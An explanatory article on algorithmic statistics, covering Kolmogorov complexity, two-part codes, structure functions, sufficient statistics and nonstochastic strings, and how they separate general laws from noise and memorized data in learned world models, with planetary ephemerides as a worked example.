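# Separating lawful structure from memorized data in learned world models

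## What are laws, noise and memorized data in a model of the world?

A world model is an internal model that a learner, whether an animal or a machine, uses to predict how its surroundings will change. *World Models* (2026), a survey of artificial world models, adds that such a model also captures how those changes depend on the learner's own actions, and that it need not reproduce the world in full detail. Part of every world model learned from data is general, like a law of motion, and applies to cases the learner has never met. The rest consists of particulars, such as facts about a particular planet or city, and errors picked up from the data. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of the mathematical theory of description length, offers exact ways to separate the two parts.

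### Two ways to keep a record of the planets

Suppose an astronomer has a long list of measured planetary positions, each slightly wrong. The astronomer could store the list as a table, with a line for every planet and date. Alternatively, the astronomer could store the law of gravity, each planet's position and velocity on one starting date, and the small correction that turns each computed position into the measured one. Both methods let the astronomer recover exactly the same measurements.

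The second way is usually much shorter. Suppose each measurement takes 30 bits, of which the law and starting conditions determine the first 24 and measurement error determines the last 6. A million measurements then take 30 million bits as a table. With the law, they take 6 million bits for corrections, plus perhaps ten thousand for the law and starting conditions. Corrections therefore make up more than 99 percent of the shorter description.

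Professional astronomers use both equations and tables. *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory makes an ephemeris, a reference record of where the planets are at each moment. The team estimated starting positions and velocities, computed the orbits from equations of motion that include the pull of 343 asteroids, and adjusted the parameters until the orbits fitted the measurements. It then stored the result as a table of polynomial coefficients, with a new set for every 32 days.

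The table's size depends on how many years it covers. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) presents a later pair of ephemerides. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650, and DE441 covers −13,200 to 17,191. NAIF, the NASA office that distributes the files, lists 114 megabytes for DE440 and two files of 1.5 gigabytes each for DE441, so about 28 times the years take up about 27 times the space. A law takes roughly the same number of bits however long the record grows, and the two ephemerides use nearly the same equations, except that DE441 leaves out the damping between the Moon's liquid core and its mantle.

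### Measuring the length of a description

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and a string of bits can encode any record. A program is also a string of bits, which a computer runs to produce an output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x. A program is self-delimiting if the computer can tell where it ends without a separate end marker.

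Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard cases. A run of ten thousand 1s has a very short program, consisting of a loop and about 13 bits to specify the number 10,000. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print them indefinitely. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 2^k can have a complexity more than k bits below its length, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

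K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Adding a Java compiler written in LISP to the front of a Java program turns it into a LISP program, so the complexities of x in the two languages differ by at most the length of a compiler, however long x is. But for any fixed string, one can choose two languages that make the gap as large as one likes (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). Claims about K are therefore safest for long strings and not very informative about any single short one. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice people use a compression program such as gzip to get a rough upper estimate.

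Shannon entropy, the older measure of information, is defined for a random source instead of a string. If a source emits outcome x with probability P(x), its entropy is H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), the average number of bits per outcome under the best possible code for that source. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) shows that the two measures can differ greatly. A source that sends one of only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, but each message may be a whole library with enormous Kolmogorov complexity. On average the difference is bounded, since for outcomes from a computable source P, the expected Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the entropy by at most K(P), the length of the shortest program for the source, plus a constant.

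### The two-part code

A two-part code describes data by giving a model, then the extra information needed to identify the data given that model. Grünwald and Vitányi also use the heavens as their example, putting the laws of gravity and the observational settings in the first part and the measurement errors in the second. In the simplest version of the theory, a model is a finite set S of strings that contains the data string x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists the set. Identifying x within S takes another log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. x takes few bits to identify in a small set, but the set itself may take a long program to describe.

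The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, turns this into a rule for learning. The best theory is the one that minimizes the total length of the theory and the data encoded with its help. This guards against overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidents in the data. Adding a term to an equation for every stray measurement usually lengthens the theory by more than it shortens the encoded data.

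The shortest total description does not necessarily have the law in its first part and the noise in its second.

### Why the total does not separate law from data

Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai (2022), in the AI Alignment Forum post *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon*, imagine a learner that takes a million readings from a device that outputs a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats. The learner starts reading partway through a cycle, so its string begins 001101001001. Any program that reproduces the string exactly must contain the roughly 333,000 bits of coin flips. For the regular part, they count only the information needed to track the position in the three-step cycle, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

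The post puts the difference at six orders of magnitude, but its figures give a ratio of about 200,000, which is closer to five. The program's loop also takes up bits, and if it takes a hundred, the ratio falls to a few thousand. Even then, nearly all of K(x) encodes coin flips that will never come up again in that order, though you can't tell this from the value of K(x) alone.

Splitting the description in two does not solve the problem. The table below gives approximate description lengths for four models of the million-bit string, assuming the coin flips have no shorter description.

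| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string of a million bits | very few | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Every string with the repeating pattern 0, 1, anything | very few | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| The same pattern, with the first 100,000 flips fixed | 100,000 | 233,000 | 333,000 |
| This string and no other | 333,000 | 0 | 333,000 |

Minimum description length rules out the first model, which misses the pattern, but it cannot choose among the other three because their total lengths differ only by small terms. Moving a coin flip from the second part of the description to the first shortens the second by one bit and lengthens the first by one bit. Grünwald and Vitányi give the same result for a string x with a 0 in every odd position and random bits elsewhere. The set of all such strings and the set containing only x are equally good by total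 length. They break the tie by choosing the simplest of the tied models, which leads to the sufficient statistics and structure functions of algorithmic statistics. Practical versions of minimum description length mostly avoid the tie because they choose from a restricted set of models, such as polynomials of each degree, that does not include "this exact string".

The post also argues that Shannon entropy errs in the opposite direction. The string has as many 0s as 1s, so a count of symbols makes it look like a million fair coin flips, at 1 bit each. Adam Scherlis objected in a comment that nobody needs to use the measure so crudely. The usual method scores a model on each symbol given the ones before it, by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. A model that tracks its place in the cycle scores 0, 0 and 1 bit in turn,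 averaging a third of a bit, and no model can do better in the long run. Scherlis noted that language models are trained on this score.

The objection is right about prediction. But if the score covers only the million readings already taken, a stored copy of the string scores better than the true model, because it gives every symbol a probability of 1 and so has zero loss. We can distinguish the copy from the true model only by testing on new readings or adding a penalty for model length, and a length penalty alone leads back to the tie in the table.

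### Hypotheses that memorize

A memorizing hypothesis fits past data by storing it, raw or compressed, so its fit to that data gives no guidance about new data. One example is the program "Print these million bits, then print zeros forever." Even a program that uses the 0-1 pattern to compress the old readings can ignore that pattern in what it prints after them.

Any learner that considers every possible program has to consider these as well. The best-known ideal learner of this sort rests on the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. In the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses, it is

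M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. In words, M(x) is the chance that a universal computer, fed coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, but every computable hypothesis starts with some weight. Sterkenburg uses this to show that, on any sequence, the total prediction loss of such a mixture, in bits, exceeds that of any one of its hypotheses by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's starting weight, which is at most ℓ bits for a program of length ℓ. Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the method's success, since the proof needs only that every hypothesis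 has some weight. The memorizing programs also have some weight, and calculating how much they keep as data accumulate is a separate step.

### Three things that are not laws

Whatever a model contains besides general rules is of three kinds, which behave very differently when new data arrive, but people often call all three "memorized".

Noise is the part of the data that no learner could have predicted and that does not help with later predictions. When Folkner and colleagues fitted the orbits of Uranus, Neptune and Pluto, the Earth's atmosphere and errors in star catalogues limited the accuracy of the positions to several thousand kilometres. Knowing the typical size of such errors is useful, but storing the error from one night does not help with predictions for the next. The digits of π also look like noise to a learner that lacks the short program for generating them or the computing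 time to run it, but they are not noise in this sense, because a learner with both could predict them.

Facts about particular things look as arbitrary as noise, but they are worth storing. The law of gravity does not determine where Mars was on the starting date, and no general principle determines that the capital of Australia is Canberra rather than Sydney. Yet every later prediction about Mars depends on its starting position. Folkner and colleagues warn that errors in the starting conditions cause errors in the planets' computed positions along their orbits that grow at least in proportion to time, so each additional correct bit in those numbers keeps improving later predictions. We therefore cannot distinguish noise from knowledge by incompressibility alone. If the device with the coin began to replay its old flips after the millionth reading, the previously useless list of stored flips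 would become the most useful thing the learner had, even though the list itself was unchanged.

A learner can also store a record in place of a rule it could have learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a program that looks up a sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table and returns the resulting board. The program is never wrong, but they see little sense in saying that it has a model of the game. They reserve "world model" for an internal state from which some simple function can compute a simplified image of the process that produced the data. Perfect accuracy is not enough for them, because the usual question is whether the accuracy will hold outside the cases already tested.

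A table is fine in itself, and anyone who has the equations behind it can extend it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory computes its tables of planetary positions from equations, but someone with only its DE440 file has no positions for the year 2651. A trained network can also learn something between a rule and a record. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, learned to predict planetary orbits through piecemeal heuristics that implied different laws of gravity for different slices of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), however, a transformer did learn a Newtonian model when its input was limited to two time steps at a time.

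A model that has memorized its data instead of learning the underlying rule predicts well only on the cases it has memorized, and a researcher who searches it for a concept such as force may find only stored examples. When the data are human choices and the aim is to learn what people value, the same confusion can lead to treating a person's mistakes as values or dismissing an unusual but sincere preference as noise.

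## How does algorithmic statistics separate structure from noise?

In the early 1970s, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to judge a model against a particular data set without assuming that a random process produced the data. He explained the idea mostly in talks and published only a short abstract about it, in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore relied partly on his contemporaries' recollections in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

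Kolmogorov's models are finite sets, as in the two-part codes described above. The K(S) bits that describe the set S hold the structure of the data string x. The log₂|S| bits of its index, which is its position in the list of members, hold the noise. Kolmogorov considered how small the noise part can become when the model part may use at most k bits. The structure function of x gives the answer for every k:

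h_x(k) = the minimum of log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

Minimum description length produced a tie between the true model and a stored copy of the data because it measures only the total length of the model and the data encoded with it. The structure function keeps the two lengths separate, which shows how much noise each extra bit of model removes.

### A string of 1,000 bits

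The table compares five models of a 1,000-bit string that contains 100 ones and has no other pattern. The string's length is taken as known, and the figures exclude the small overheads that depend on the programming language.

| Model | Model bits | Noise bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with fewer than 125 ones | 3 | 536 | 539 |
| Strings with exactly 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
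| The same, with 200 bits of the index fixed | 210 | 264 | 474 |
| This string and no other | 474 | 0 | 474 |

For a 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, three bits of model are enough to specify which eighth of the range from 0 to 1,000 contains the number of ones. Specifying the exact number takes about 10 bits and leaves about 2^464 possible strings, or about 464 bits of noise. The first three bits remove nearly half the noise, and the next seven remove about ten bits each. After that, each extra bit of model removes only one bit of noise.

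The fourth model can be built from the third by numbering all the strings that have exactly 100 ones, cutting the list into 2^200 equal parts and keeping the part that contains x. Naming that part takes 200 bits and shortens the index by 200 bits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that this works for any set, apart from a small number of extra bits to mark where the part number ends. The reverse, going from a smaller set to a larger and simpler one with the same total, is not always possible. They therefore prefer the larger set when two totals are equal.

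The structure function of this string starts at 1,000 noise bits and drops to 464 once the model has 10 bits. After that, each additional model bit removes one noise bit, until none are left at 474 model bits. These additional model bits are memorization. A 300-bit model on this part of the curve contains the number of ones, plus 290 bits of detail about this particular string. If the string came from a coin that lands on 1 a tenth of the time, knowing the number of ones helps predict the next toss, but the other 290 bits do not.

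The curve also measures how well x can be predicted. Any set S of equally long strings that contains x can serve as a predictor. After some bits of x have been read, the predicted probability of a 1 is the share of the strings in S matching those bits that continue with a 1. The predictor's total loss on x (the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the actual bits) is exactly log₂|S|. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, up to small terms, the lowest possible loss on x for any predictor of complexity k is h_x(k). The structure function therefore gives the best achievable training loss at each model size, and this loss keeps falling throughout the range where the models only memorize.

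### The sufficiency line

The two parts of the code together form a program for x, so their total length is at least K(x), up to a constant. The structure function therefore never falls below the diagonal K(x) − k, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the sufficiency line. A model on this line is a sufficient statistic, meaning its two-part code is as short as the shortest description of the data. The simplest model on the line is the minimal sufficient statistic.

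In the example, K(x) is about 474 bits. The curve first meets the line at 10 bits, where the model is the set of strings with exactly 100 ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi count those 10 bits as the meaningful information in the string and the other 464 as noise. Simpler models underfit because they miss some of the pattern, while more complex models on the line overfit by storing noise.

Kolmogorov used the curve in his abstract to distinguish two senses of randomness. A string with no short description is random in a merely negative sense. It is "probabilistically random" in a positive sense only if the curve drops to the diagonal at a small k and then follows it, as it does here.

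The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term "sufficient statistic" in 1922 for a summary that keeps all the information a sample contains about an unknown quantity. For the bias of a coin, the number of heads in a series of flips is sufficient, because once that number is known, all arrangements of the heads are equally likely whatever the bias. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi prove that a summary is sufficient in Fisher's sense exactly when it is, with high probability, sufficient in the algorithmic sense.

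A sufficient statistic for a coin's bias can still fail to be a sufficient statistic for an individual string. Gács and colleagues give the example of 1010...10, in which half the bits are ones. If the string is 1,000 bits long, the count of 500 ones is a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias. But the string's index in the set of all 1,000-bit strings with 500 ones takes about 995 bits, while a short loop can print the string. The set is not a sufficient statistic for the string because it does not capture the alternation.

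The diagonal part of the curve has small bumps. Any string has only a limited number of exactly sufficient statistics, and between them the curve drifts off the line by an amount on the order of the logarithm of the string's length. Most theorems in the field ignore terms of that size. For a 1,000-bit string, log₂ 1,000 is about 10 bits, which is as large as the whole model in the example. The example shows how the arithmetic works, but the theorems are informative only when the string is long and the quantities in question are much larger than the logarithm of its length.

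### Typical members of a set

A good model should leave no regularity in the data unexplained. The randomness deficiency measures how far a model falls short of this:

δ(x | S) = log₂|S| − K(x | S),

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has S as an input. If x is a typical member of S, no program can single it out in fewer bits than its index takes, and the deficiency is near zero. Among all strings of 1,000 bits, the example string has an index of 1,000 bits but a description of 474, so its deficiency is 526. Roughly, at most one member of a set in 2^c has a deficiency above c, so the string is extremely untypical of that set. Among the strings with exactly 100 ones, its deficiency is about zero.

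A string with a small deficiency has every simple property that nearly all members of the set have. Vereshchagin and Vitányi use a picture of rain to explain why this matters for compression. A sender with little bandwidth can transmit just that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can fill in the drops at random. If the original was a typical picture of rain, the substitute works just as well.

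The noise part of the code must take the full log₂|S| bits, even when a shorter description of x exists. If a learner counted only K(x | S) bits for noise, the set of all 1,000-bit strings would need almost no bits for the model and 474 bits for noise, the same total as the set of strings with exactly 100 ones. The learner would then have no reason to prefer the second set, which is the correct model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi make the same point with a string of zeros. With shortest descriptions as the measure, a fair coin explains the string as well as a coin that always lands on 0, although a fair coin is overwhelmingly unlikely to have produced it.

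A bad model can also have a small deficiency. Every string is a typical member of the set that contains only that string. Vereshchagin and Shen give a less obvious case, in which they spoil a good model by removing one unrelated string from it. In the example, this means removing a randomly chosen string y from the set of all strings with exactly 100 ones. The string x is as typical of the reduced set as it was of the full one, and its index still takes 464 bits. But a program for the set now has to specify y, which lengthens the model's description from 10 bits to 474 and brings the total to 938.

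### Why the shortest code gives the best fit

The ideal model is simple and has a small randomness deficiency, but no program can compute the deficiency. A program can show that the deficiency is at least a certain size by finding shorter and shorter descriptions of x, but there is no general way to show that it is small. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists competing to explain the same data. Even a scientist with a perfect model cannot convince the others that its deficiency is negligible. The length of a two-part code is much easier to check, because anyone can add the length of the program to log₂|S| and compare the totals.

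The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi justifies using code length instead. Let β_x(k) be the smallest deficiency that x has in any set of complexity at most k. Then, up to logarithmic terms,

β_x(k) = h_x(k) + k − K(x).

The right-hand side is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line. So among sets of a given complexity that contain the data, the smallest gives the shortest two-part code, and the data are as typical in it as that complexity allows.

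The second model in the table illustrates the formula. Its total is 65 bits above K(x). Given that set, a program needs about 7 bits to specify the number of ones and 464 to specify their arrangement, or 471 in total. The index takes 536 bits, so the deficiency is also 65 bits.

The theorem holds for every individual string, whereas the usual guarantees in statistics hold only with high probability. It also does not assume that the models under consideration include the process that produced the data.

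Half of the theorem is easy, and Gács and colleagues had already noted it. One can describe x by describing S and then describing x given S, so K(x) is at most K(S) + K(x | S). The deficiency therefore never exceeds the amount by which the two-part code is longer than K(x). Gács and colleagues left open whether the converse holds. It is difficult to prove because of sets like the one with y removed, in which x is typical but the two-part code is much longer than K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi had to show that whenever such a set exists, a simpler one does equally well.

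Vereshchagin and Shen give a particularly clear version of the proof. Let A be a set of complexity i with about 2^j members, including x. Let d be the excess length of A's code minus the deficiency of x, in bits. By a standard identity, d equals K(A | x), the number of bits needed to describe A to someone who already has x. In the example with y removed, i is 474, j is 464, and d is 464, the number of bits needed to specify y.

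The first step is to show that many other sets resemble A. Given x, a computer can run all programs of up to i bits and list every set they print that contains x and has at most 2^j members. If this list were short, A's position in it would be a short description of A, which would contradict the value of d. So the list contains about 2^d sets. In the example, these sets include those formed by deleting some other string instead of y.

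The second step counts set memberships. There are at most about 2^i sets of complexity i, each with at most 2^j members, so there are at most about 2^(i+j) memberships. At most about 2^(i+j−d) strings can therefore belong to 2^d of these sets, and x is one of them. Dividing these strings into blocks of 2^j gives about 2^(i−d) blocks, so identifying the block that contains x takes only about i − d bits, and the index of x within it still takes j bits. The block is a new model of x, the same size as A but simpler by d bits. In the example, its complexity is 474 − 464 = 10 bits, the same as that of the original model before y was removed.

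A program that prints a block must detect when the block is complete, but the list of heavily covered strings keeps growing as more programs finish. Vereshchagin and Shen solve this by releasing strings in batches. Whenever a string has appeared in 2^d sets, the procedure releases it along with every other string that has appeared in at least half that many. At least 2^(d−1) more sets must then appear before another string can reach 2^d, so there are only about 2^(i−d) batches, up to a factor of two. The procedure can cut each batch into blocks as soon as the batch appears.

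The procedure builds the new model from scratch, as a block of whatever strings happened to come out together, instead of choosing it from the sets already listed. So the theorem guarantees that a simpler model with an equally good fit exists, but not that a person would recognize it as an explanation.

### Probability distributions, functions and sophistication

Scientific models are more often probability distributions than finite sets, but Kolmogorov pointed out that this makes little difference. With a computable distribution P as the model, the noise takes −log₂ P(x) bits. A finite set becomes a distribution if all its members get equal probability. A distribution yields a finite set if we take all strings that are about as probable as x or more so. This set cannot be too large, because probabilities add up to at most 1. In the example, the noise takes 469 bits if the model is a coin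 that lands on 1 with probability one tenth, compared with 464 bits for the set.

Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, develops the theory for a still more general kind of model, a function f that produces x from some input d. Here K(f) measures the structure, and the length of d measures the noise. The computer scientist Moshe Koppel had introduced this version in the 1980s as a generalization of the minimal sufficient statistic. He called the complexity of the simplest adequate function the sophistication of x:

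soph(x) = the minimum of K(f), over all total functions f with f(d) = x for some d and K(f) + length(d) = K(x), up to a constant.

Koppel described sophistication as the size of the part of an object that contains "the aggregate of its projectible properties", meaning those that carry over to new cases. A string of 1,000 fair coin flips is very complex but has sophistication near zero, because a function that returns its input unchanged is adequate for it. The string with 100 ones has sophistication of about 10 bits.

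A total function gives an output for every input. Vitányi shows that the definition is useless without this condition. One could otherwise choose f to be a universal computer, which has a short, fixed description, and let d be the shortest program for x. The whole description would then count as noise, and every string would have a sophistication of about zero.

A similar safeguard for finite sets requires the program for S to list all its members and then stop. Gács and colleagues also study a looser kind of description, which reveals roughly how large the set is but not when the list is complete. With such descriptions, the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x) is a minimal sufficient statistic for x, so the model depends only on x's complexity. The first n digits of π would then have the same model as many patternless strings of about log₂ n bits.

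With these safeguards, sets, distributions and total functions give the same amount of structure for any string, up to a term logarithmic in its length. Vitányi takes this agreement as evidence that the division between structure and noise does not depend on the kind of model chosen.

### Several models of one picture

Two models can both be sufficient while treating different features of the data as structure. Gács and colleagues give the example of a painting, where the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer.

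Vereshchagin and Vitányi work out a similar case. They divide a string into patches of equal length and use the number of ones in each patch to represent its colour. If a certain number represents cobalt blue, any patternless arrangement of that many ones is a typical cobalt blue patch. The sequence of colours makes up the image. One possible model is the set of all strings with the same colour as the original in every patch. A larger set contains every string whose image belongs to some class, such as the possible versions of an intended scene. Another specifies only the colour of a single patch. Each can be a sufficient statistic only if everything it leaves unspecified is random, so the single-patch model would fail for any real picture.

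They also list a model for colours alone and one for colours and image together, but these two sets, as defined, have the same members, because fixing the colour of every patch fixes the image. The example still works with the other models. Suppose the picture is a typical member of the class of scenes and each patch is typical of its colour. Then the set that fixes every patch and the set that allows any scene in the class can both lie on the sufficiency line. The composition of this particular picture counts as structure under the first model and as noise under the second. If the class is simpler to describe than the particular image, the second set is the simpler model, so the rule of taking the minimal sufficient statistic favours it.

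The same choice arises with the planets. Vereshchagin and Vitányi put the law of gravity in the meaningful part of the description and its parameter settings in the accidental part. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi puts both in the meaningful part and leaves only the measurement errors as noise. If the planets' starting positions cannot be compressed, the two divisions have about the same total length. The model that allows any starting positions is then simpler, because its program contains the law but not the positions.

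A minimal sufficient statistic can therefore leave the starting position of Mars, a particular fact that a learner needs to keep, in the noise part of a description, so discarding that part is not always safe.

### Which curves are possible

The structure function of an n-bit string x must start at n or below, fall by at least one noise bit for each extra model bit, and reach zero at K(x), all up to small terms. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's second main theorem is that for any curve meeting these constraints, there is a string whose structure function stays close to it. The error is logarithmic in n, plus a term for the complexity of the curve.

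The existence of a suitable string follows largely from a counting argument. For a given curve, the sets that would lie below it are those too small for their complexity. Each such set A has fewer than 2^(n−K(A)) members. The sum of 2^(−K(A)) over all sets is at most 1, so together these sets contain fewer than 2^n strings. At least one string of n bits therefore belongs to none of them, and its structure function cannot drop below the curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi take the first such string and show, with a longer argument, that its structure function does not rise far above the curve either.

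K(x) alone therefore reveals very little about how much structure a string has. Two 1,000-bit strings may both have a complexity of 474 bits, even though one has an adequate model of 10 bits and the other has no good model much simpler than the string itself.

The theorem also allows curves with more than one steep drop. A curve might drop steeply at 10 bits, fall by one bit for each bit added to the model until the model reaches 200 bits, and then drop steeply again because 200 bits are enough to describe a richer model. A learner with a 150-bit model would find that each extra bit of model removed only one bit of noise, exactly as it does during memorization, although there was still structure to discover. The learner could distinguish the two cases by the curve's height above the sufficiency line, but measuring that height requires knowing K(x), which no program can compute for every string.

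## When does the separation break down?

One curve the theorem allows falls by only one noise bit per model bit until the model is as complex as the string, then drops straight to zero. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string with this curve antistochastic. Such a string may be highly compressible, but no model much simpler than the string accounts for its compressibility.

### Strings with no simple model

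A string is stochastic if it is a typical member of some simple model, and nonstochastic otherwise. Nonstochastic strings are hard to obtain. A simple string is always stochastic, because the set containing only that string is a simple model. A string drawn at random from a simple set is almost certainly typical of that set.

Vereshchagin and Shen use a counting argument like the one for the curves to prove that nonstochastic strings exist. The sets with complexity at most 300,000 and at most 2^600,000 members together contain at most about 2^900,000 strings, so they miss almost all strings of a million bits. If u is the first string they miss, in dictionary order, then any model of u with at most 300,000 bits leaves more than 600,000 bits of noise.

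Yet u has a description of only about 300,000 bits. A computer can find u if it is given the longest-running program among those of up to 300,000 bits that eventually halt. It runs that program to the end, runs every other program of up to 300,000 bits for the same number of steps, and uses the sets they have printed to find u. So u has a randomness deficiency of at least about 300,000 bits in every model of up to 300,000 bits. The simplest good model is the set containing only u, which is as complex as u itself.

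The recipe requires knowing which program up to a given length runs longest before stopping. This amounts to solving the halting problem for all programs up to that length, which means deciding whether each one will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general. The mathematician Leonid Levin used this connection to explain why nonstochastic strings should not turn up in practice.

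Levin explained why a nonstochastic string contains a lot of information about the halting problem. A computer can list all strings of complexity at most K(x) in the order in which it finds programs for them. If x appears early, the list can be cut into large blocks, and the block containing x is a simple model with a short two-part code. A nonstochastic x must therefore appear near the end, so anyone who has x can run the list until x appears and learn approximately how many strings the full list contains. The leading digits of that number are enough to determine which short programs halt.

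The second step shows that randomized programs almost never produce such information. If x contains d bits of information about some fixed string, knowing that string raises the probability of x by a factor of 2^d. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so without that knowledge all such x together have probability at most 2^(−d). Vereshchagin and Shen conclude that the n-bit strings with no good model of α bits have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−α) times a power of n.

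Levin's independence postulate extends the claim to the physical world. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) states it for two sequences, one defined by an n-bit mathematical statement and the other located in the physical world by a k-bit instruction, such as an internet address. Under the postulate, the two share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. The halting sequence, which records which programs halt, has a short mathematical definition, so data with a short address can contain very little information about it.

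The reply rules out nonstochastic data but creates another problem. Epstein bounds the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic of x by the information x shares with the halting sequence, plus logarithmic terms. The bound is based on earlier work by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi. Under the postulate, it implies that every physical data set has a sufficient statistic of very few bits. If some measurements followed a law that takes 10,000 bits to state, their minimal sufficient statistic would still be far smaller than that, so nearly all of the law would count as noise. Epstein compares unrestricted two-part codes to astrology, which is compatible with any observation, and concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on the models allowed.

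The postulate is unproven, and Epstein notes that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under that interpretation, measuring the spins of a million electrons would create a world where a long stretch of halting information has a short address.

The proved bound for randomized programs assumes that the string's length is given. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, drops this assumption and finds that, with finite sets as models, nonstochastic objects make up a constant fraction of the total probability above any high level of complexity. The typical members of a simple set all have about the same complexity, and that number is easy to describe. Many objects have a complexity that is hard to describe, so no simple set fits them. A simple probability distribution can cover outcomes of many different complexities, and with distributions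 as models, nonstochastic objects become exponentially rare again.

Objects that lack a good model also become rare if the limit on the model's complexity grows with the data. In *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, Vovk (2026) shows that if a model may be up to 1 percent as complex as the object, the objects of complexity above 10,000 that lack a good model have a combined probability of about 2^(−100), up to a constant factor.

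### What a program can find out about the curve

An algorithm can approach the structure function from above. It runs all programs of up to k bits in parallel, and whenever one prints a set containing x and stops, the algorithm records the size of the set. The smallest size so far is an upper bound on h_x(k), and the bound eventually reaches the true value. But we can never tell when it has, because a program that is still running may yet print a smaller set.

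The table shows from which side a program can approach each quantity, based on the results of Vereshchagin and Vitányi and Vereshchagin and Shen.

| Quantity | From above | From below |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity K(x) | yes | no |
| Structure function h_x(k) | yes | no |
| Shortest two-part code with a model of at most k bits | yes | no |
| Randomness deficiency of x in a given set | no | yes |
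| Smallest deficiency over all models of at most k bits | no | no |

The smallest deficiency is the length of the shortest two-part code minus K(x). An estimate of it falls when we find a better model and rises when we find a shorter program for x.

To certify that a model is the minimal sufficient statistic, a program would have to show that x has no shorter description and that no simpler model does equally well. Knowing K(x) would settle the first point but not the second, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print an equally good model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no algorithm can find the minimal sufficient statistic even when it is given both x and K(x).

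They reply that a scientist wants the best model rather than a number that measures how good it is. A search that keeps the shortest two-part code found so far can only improve, and it eventually reaches the shortest one for any given limit on the model. The scientist will never know when to stop, as with most scientific theories.

*Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) keeps the idea of the curve but replaces K(S) with a computable measure of model complexity. The position of the boundary between structure and noise then depends on the measure chosen.

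### Models made of halting information

Suppose someone digitizes an old recording covered in dust and scratches. Vereshchagin and Shen ask whether its minimal sufficient statistic might be the original signal plus a few facts about the noise. If so, finding it would restore the recording, but a very different kind of model does equally well.

The list of all strings of complexity at most m, in the order a computer finds them, can be split into blocks whose sizes are decreasing powers of two. For example, a list of 13 strings splits into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The tenth string is in the block of 4, which can serve as its model. To find that block, a program needs m and the first two digits of 1101, which is 13 in binary. In general, a block of 2^j strings takes about m − j bits to describe, and the index of a string in it takes j bits. The total is about m, so if m equals K(x), the block containing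 x is a sufficient statistic.

Vereshchagin and Shen show that for every model of x, some block of this kind is at least as simple and gives a two-part code at least as short, up to logarithmic terms. The description of a block contains only the leading digits of a count, which is information about the halting problem. If the structure function falls steeply just before it reaches the sufficiency line, every minimal sufficient statistic contains this same information. Two unrelated recordings whose minimal models have equal complexity would therefore yield the same "structure", which Vereshchagin and Shen say "looks like a failure".

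Vereshchagin (2009), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistic Revisited*, constructs a string with two very different minimal sufficient statistics. The string is a nonstochastic part y, with 2k bits and complexity k, followed by k random bits. One model is the set of all strings that begin with y and continue with any k bits, which removes exactly the noise. The other adds every string of complexity below k to that set. The additions at most double the set's size, so picking out the data takes at most one more bit. Describing the set still takes about k bits, because the number of short programs that halt is enough to compute both y and the added strings. The two models are equally good by code length, although the added strings have nothing to do with the data.

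### Strong models

The proposed fix is to accept a model only if a short total program (one that halts on every input) can compute the model from the data. Vereshchagin and Shen call such a model strong.

The set of 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones is a strong model of each of its members, because a program can count the ones in any input and print all strings of the same length with that count. Blocks in the list of strings up to a given complexity are different. The obvious program for finding a string's block runs through the list until the string appears. If the string is too complex to be on the list, the program never halts, so it is not total. Alexey Milovanov proved that some strings have a strong minimal sufficient statistic but no strong block of similar size and complexity.

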